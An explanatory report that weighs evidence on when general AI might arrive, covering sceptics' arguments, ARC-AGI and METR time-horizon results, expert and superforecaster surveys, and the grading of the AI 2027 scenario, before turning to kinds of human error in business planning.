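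The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who have shortened their forecasts since the report are moving in the right direction, though he worries some are going too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace for months. One reason is that both companies benefit from appearing to move fast, and METR's staff could look at the data behind the claim.

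Laboratories could settle some of this cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A randomized trial that gave some teams a newer model than others would directly measure how much greater AI capability adds to research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

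## Why do some researchers doubt that general AI is near, and how have their arguments fared?

Faster research will bring general AI soon only if today's methods can lead to it. In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people in the field, mainly academics. About 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

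This survey is now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since changed their methods. It also covered only scaling, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a new method to succeed within a few years. The sceptics' arguments are more useful than a count of sceptics, because most of the arguments imply that AI systems will fail at particular things.

### A model of the world

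Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but not through language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of its possible actions. People and animals build theirs mostly by watching and acting. LeCun doubts that text can replace this, and calculates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

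LeCun gave an example in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. He was wrong, as GPT-4 could answer such questions little more than a year later.

LeCun also argues that errors build up as a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1−e)^n. When e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has less than one chance in 20,000.

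LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from an error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, examined 63 failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 failures, the older model, a version of GPT-4, kept repeating an action that didn't work. The newer one, o1, did this in only 2 of 32. Models that correct their mistakes can work for much longer than LeCun's formula suggests, although uncorrected mistakes will still add up.

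Whether a language model has a world model seems to depend on the model and what it is modeling. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, the moves it proposed changed to match. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours, as a delivery firm must when a road is closed.

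More recent models can do better than this in unfamiliar settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, describes how Astra played games that came with no instructions. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, worked out where the objects were and how they interacted, recorded this in its own shorthand, and used its notes to plan. ARC Prize calls these notes "compact symbolic world models".

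This is strong evidence against the broad claim that systems built on language models can't form a world model and plan with it. But the games are turn-based and have fixed rules, while LeCun is mainly concerned with the continuous physical world, where a robot has to predict how a wet box will behave when lifted. That part of his objection still stands. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build world models at his own company.

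### Outside the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize badly to cases unlike their training examples. In one early demonstration, a network learned to copy even numbers written in binary, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he recommended combining networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables as an ordinary computer program does.

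His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in March 2022. Its forecast of slower progress was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later and, by METR's measure, could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes with a 50% success rate. The best model of spring 2026 had the same success rate on tasks that take people at least sixteen hours.

Marcus, however, argued in 2025 that the recent gains had vindicated him, because leading systems now write and run code, which is a symbolic tool. Astra fits this description, since it built board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game when testers let it run programs. This supports his view that symbols are valuable, but he had expected that engineers would need to build in the symbolic machinery, and here the network wrote it.

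The evidence on generalization is less clear than either side suggests. In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on increasingly long puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The models managed small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the stack grew, even when the researchers gave them the method. Marcus asked whether this was a knockout blow. Critics replied that ten disks take at least 1,023 moves and that some answers had run into a length limit. They also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models that failed to list all the moves could often write a short program that did.

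His complaint about reliability has held up better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test from November 2026 in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's own account, its newest model got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

Marcus has also made predictions that nobody can check yet. In 2022 he listed tasks that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description. The coding task is close to the error-free problem solving that some people expect a singularity to bring to business.

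### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, criticized AI researchers in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for measuring a system's skill instead of how efficiently it acquires skill. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after ten million games and the other after a thousand, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

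He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so stored knowledge should be little help.

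Language models did very badly on these puzzles for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize then introduced ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The best commercial models went from about 3% in spring 2025 to about 95% in 2026. The open competition is a stricter test because entries run offline with limited computing power. Its winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, gives the same score and adds that the system used open-source AI.

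ARC Prize questioned what the earlier gains meant. Its technical report on the previous contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their training had covered the relevant knowledge. The foundation had noticed that one Google model used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt contained only numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A system can become very good at one type of puzzle this way without learning new types more efficiently, so the scores on ARC-AGI-2 are weak evidence against Chollet's view.

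### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It puts the player in a simple turn-based game without stating the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real-world tasks make the same demands on agents. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses, which brings it closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

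About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them. The table shows the best AI scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Reported in December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

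ARC Prize (2026) described the games as still hard for AI, and within weeks Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record. The Decoder reported that the foundation attributed the jump to better logical reasoning. The December figure, from Faisal's article, is less certain than the others.

ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Instead, under OpenAI's preferred conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. Within these games, then, a machine now learns from less experience than people do. But Chollet's definition also accounts for what the learner already knows. Astra started with far more training than any human player, so by that definition it may still be the less efficient learner.

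### The 99.9% score

Many reports of Astra's launch gave its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. Astra earned that score with a harness called the Provider Adapter, not the standard one. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

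The adapter greatly raised Astra's score. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Within the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

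OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. ARC Prize answered, according to The Decoder, that standard conditions make comparisons between companies fair. Both are right about different uses of the score. A firm that buys a model will run it with whatever software works best, so the adapter score is closer to what the firm would get. Anyone measuring progress since March has to use the standard score.

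ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. That would be a significant change, because most people don't find this easy, and Chollet's test for general AI has been whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines.

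### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that language models lack continual learning. If a user tells a model something, the model won't remember it in the next conversation, because conversations don't change the numbers that store what it knows.

Patel had illustrated the problem a few months earlier with a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to another student who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks companies do much the same when they improve a language model by rewriting its instructions.

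Using notes, Astra learned the rules of each game while playing it, and applied them well enough to beat most people. Karpathy's objection is therefore much weaker for work whose lessons fit into a few pages of notes. It is still a good objection to using AI for work that takes months to learn, because much of what people learn in such work is never written down, and the ARC-AGI-3 games don't test for that kind of knowledge.

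Kwa and colleagues found some evidence of how much this matters when they gave AI agents real jobs from METR's own software projects and timed two groups of people on the same jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. In this small experiment, an agent performed like a skilled newcomer to the project, and it would start as a newcomer again the next day.

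### Narrow success and general progress

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a reason to distrust all such records in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes AI's history as a cycle of confident predictions followed by disappointment, and blames several fallacies. The main one is assuming that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Another is assuming that what people find hard must be hard for machines, when in fact computers beat people at chess long before they could clear a table.

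The ARC-AGI tests partly support her view. Models that had nearly mastered the grid puzzles scored less than 1% when ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. But if all the successes had been narrow, each new test should have challenged models for about as long as the one before. ARC-AGI-1 did so for five years and ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and the leading model scored more than 50% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Some of this speed may come from developers targeting the tests, since four leading laboratories were already reporting ARC-AGI scores in 2025.

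Mitchell and her colleagues also reported in 2025 that some AI models could match people's accuracy on simple ARC-style puzzles. When asked for the rule, however, the models more often than people gave one that relied on superficial features and only happened to fit. Such a model would look as good as a person until it met a case where its rule and the intended one gave different answers.

Mathematics is the clearest example of AI learning to do a very hard task before easy ones. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, could take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

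Anyone who thought Tier 4 was out of reach for language models was wrong, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, though Epoch withheld some. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4 doesn't measure how well a model decides which questions are worth asking, which is much of a mathematician's work.

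AI has progressed more slowly at physical work, as Mitchell would expect. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is progress, but the robot still gets one part in 25 wrong at a job that a new employee could learn in a morning.

### The length of tasks

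METR designed the time horizon to avoid depending on any one type of puzzle. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, ranging from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They timed skilled people on most of them, had AI agents attempt them all, and fitted a curve for each agent:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a third of four-hour tasks and two-thirds of one-hour tasks.

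The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) excludes such models when fitting its own trend to the data.

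This is the best evidence against the view that progress has stalled, and it also partly counters Mitchell's argument. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes factors like changing surroundings and limited resources. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they were improving on them about as fast as on the less messy ones.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

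Their correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the upward trend holds, but a horizon in minutes can exaggerate or understate the improvement from one model to the next.

They also found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. In 83% of cases, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts. An agent can therefore do some tasks at its 50% horizon nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each, and a manager can't tell from a task's length alone which kind it is.

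The measure is also weak evidence about work outside software. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score all of METR's tasks, and that AI learns best from tasks of this kind. AI still fails at some spatial reasoning problems that people solve in seconds. Nguyen and Fithian cite research on a broad range of economically useful tasks in which the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. They see no reason to expect the pattern to continue for tasks longer than today's longest, which take about 30 hours. Mitchell's warning therefore still applies to extending the trend from software to running a company.

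### The argument from complex systems

A few sceptics think that general AI will never come. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body. Such a system keeps changing how it behaves, so data about its past don't represent its future. They conclude that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce its abilities in a computer.

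They applied this to language and predicted that machines would not master conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. If they meant that machines couldn't hold a useful conversation, they were wrong. They can reply that fluent text isn't mastery because the machine doesn't mean anything by it, but that argument resembles Searle's and puts no limit on what a machine can do.

The argument's weak step is its assumption that a machine must model the human system to match human abilities. Language models are a counterexample, as they are to Aleksander's similar objection to Chalmers. The concern about changing conditions is still sensible. A system that has learned from ten years of sales may be badly wrong after a new competitor opens across the road. But human managers have this problem too, so it doesn't show that people have an ability no machine could match.

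### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect methods and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations somewhat more often than chance, which is a very low standard for human-like intelligence.

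The proof works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also efficiently solve another that mathematicians believe to be hard. The other problem is to decide whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. Solving it efficiently would overturn a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept, so the time Dr Ingenia needs must grow explosively as the situations get more complicated. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that present systems can at best be "decoys", which look human-like without being so.

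Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works for the pattern people actually produce, which may be much easier to learn than the worst case. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for real learning systems' built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others.

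Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would apply to learning any skill from examples, including many that machines have already learned. Route planning shows why the worst case can mislead. Finding the shortest tour through a set of stops belongs to the same family of hard problems, and no known method is fast for every set. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest tour through a real set of 85,900 points, and delivery firms routinely get good routes from ordinary software.

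Even without the proof, some human abilities may still be too hard to learn from examples. Nobody knows which abilities those would be, and researchers can't use complexity theory to identify them until somebody describes human behaviour in mathematical terms.

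## When do forecasters expect general AI, and how good have such forecasts been?

Nobody has shown that general AI is impossible, but anyone who says it will come soon is relying on a forecast, and the early forecasts were poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Both were wrong. Two later forecasts could still prove right. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

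Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no sign that experts' predictions differed from other people's, or that newer predictions differed from those that had already failed. One likely reason is that people who predict general AI don't get the quick feedback that weather forecasters do. Simon, for example, had to wait twenty years to find out whether his prediction was right.

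Some recent predictions have also been too early. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Elon Musk predicted general AI by 2025 and then changed the year to 2026.

### Forecasts from 2026 and their definitions

Forecasters now give dates from 2027 to the end of the century, but they are often forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts and staff at AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The panel's latest dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

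AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest AI Impacts survey, which came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research. The group's newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

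| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
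| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

In the same AI Impacts survey, respondents put full automation of occupations 56 years after machines that can do every task better and more cheaply. The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so such machines could presumably take over every occupation. In the previous edition, from 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues found an even bigger gap, between 2047 and 2116. The survey team doesn't know why it is so large. Some respondents may think of particular jobs when they read "occupation" and find them harder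 to imagine without people.

The wording of the question therefore changes the forecast date more than eight years of progress did. The forecast date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest one. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the newest survey replied. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

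The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional on most of its expert panel agreeing before 2100 that general AI exists. The experts give that an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80%, as if the medians were one person's forecast, gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' median is slightly earlier, at 2047. The definition also limits cost, so a system that did all this work at six times the price of a person wouldn't count.

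A physical requirement can make the forecast date for general AI later. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires, among other things, a machine that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Its question about "weakly general" AI has no such requirement, and the forecast date is about four years earlier. The date for the first general AI system has changed little since early 2026, when TechBullion reported it as 2033.

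Some prominent forecasts don't define general AI. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to grade this fairly in a year's time. Benaich grades his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 and described what it means by the term. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a prediction, but considers it unlikely to come true.

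### Research projects that take months

Chan and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, instead of asking people for a date. Their tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do AI research projects lasting months.

The result depends heavily on that rate. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every three months, it will be more than three working years by mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, the horizon will be about five working weeks by then. The forecast of several months holds if the doubling time stays below about five months.

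### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* describes a detailed course of events that others can check, so it is unusually easy to grade. It wasn't meant as a median forecast of everything in it. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), two methods gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman programmer, but the range he thought 80% likely extended to 2039 with one method and beyond 2050 with the other.

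In February 2026, the scenario's forecasters graded their own predictions and found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they put it at 70–90%. They also listed predictions that had failed: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, laboratories were less secure than the scenario said, and a survey showed that public attention to AI had grown much less than predicted.

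An average like this can hide slow progress on the most important measure, how much AI speeds up research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts noted that the earlier grade relied largely on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the authors themselves estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection. This is true, but revenue is weak evidence of whether AI will automate research, which the scenario's later events depend on.

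The November forecast reverses this criticism. It relies on METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's pace had about doubled but said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

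The group's dates have also moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original forecast, mainly because of improvements to the model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A firm shouldn't build a plan on the latest date, because another update could move it by a year or more.

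Lifland and colleagues support their new date with several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from the same company over the same few months.

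### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Early forecasters expected too much of AI, but recent forecasters have mostly expected too little, at least on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for thousands of forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

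The institute's 2026 panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. AI had almost reached that level within weeks. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks many such forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did so somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. The biggest error was in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed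 to have solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts for the same period were fairly accurate or predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

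| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These results don't clearly justify bringing every date for general AI forward. The panels that expect it around mid-century have underestimated AI's test scores, and a group that expects it by 2030 did quite well. But among the AI Digest's forecasters, people who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about general AI if they differ on how much those scores mean.

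Forecasters have also predicted AI's test results better than its effects, where their record is mixed. They underestimated revenue by almost half, but Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A firm needs to know when AI will do the firm's own work reliably, and nobody has a long record of forecasting that.

Even specialists who know the data well can make these mistakes. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. A month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

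### Will progress triple its speed?

General AI could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, so METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about acceleration. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress here means growth in training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold gain. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

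METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' estimate hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups therefore thought that AI could reach the level Chan and colleagues expect by 2028 without progress becoming three times as fast. They disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median estimate of the probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

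METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Participants also answered before the acceleration that METR now estimates has occurred at Anthropic. Even if that estimate is right, a doubled pace wouldn't be enough, because progress would have to average three times the old rate over 2027 and 2028, the last two-year period that counts.

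### If nobody slows down

Many of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. AI Impacts asks researchers to suppose that science continues without disruption. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. Chan and colleagues simply extend a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has no such condition, so its panelists had to allow for slowdowns themselves. This may explain a little of the difference between their dates and the others.

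The assumption is now doubtful. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models in August and September 2026, as Axios and the Associated Press reported, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress. A pause of a few weeks would hardly affect a forecast of 2050, but it could move a forecast of late 2027 into 2028. Lifland and colleagues want a much longer, industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, and argue that their own forecast makes the pause urgent. If governments and companies took their advice, the event they forecast would not happen by the date they predict.

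## Can the solution to a business problem be free of error?

A firm with a correct forecast of when general AI will arrive still wouldn't know whether the AI's solutions will work. The last premise of the claim is that human error disappears once people stop designing the solutions. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an error and how much of a solution comes from its designer.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

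The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, notes that error has no universally accepted definition, but that most people think it involves some kind of deviation. Here an error is a departure from an intended result. Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, excludes failures due to chance. The Flight Safety Foundation repeats his example of a pedestrian struck by falling space debris, who doesn't reach their destination but hasn't made an error.

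James Reason sorts errors by where an action goes wrong. In a slip, the person carries out a good plan badly, like a doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, like a nurse forgetting to give a dose on time. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly, but the plan is inadequate. For example, a junior doctor might give a kidney patient the normal dose of an antibiotic because he doesn't know that such patients need a different dose.

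Slips can be disastrous. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he usually drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Software doesn't get distracted, so the claim is right about errors of this kind. But Reason thinks one principle, under-specification, explains nearly all human error. When attention, memory or knowledge leaves a gap, the mind fills it with a frequent, familiar response. A machine given an incomplete brief also has to fill the gaps, and the familiar answer may be wrong there too.

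### From goal to checking

Suppose a retailer with 40 shops asks an AI system for a plan for stocking patio heaters that minimises cost. The system designs the plan, but the plan also depends on several other stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who can still make an error |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The owner decides what the firm wants from its stock | The owner |
| Specification | A manager turns this into costs and limits | The manager, or the system if it helps |
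| Data | Shops record sales and stock, and suppliers quote delivery dates | Shop staff and suppliers |
| Plan | The system works out what to order | The system and its developers |
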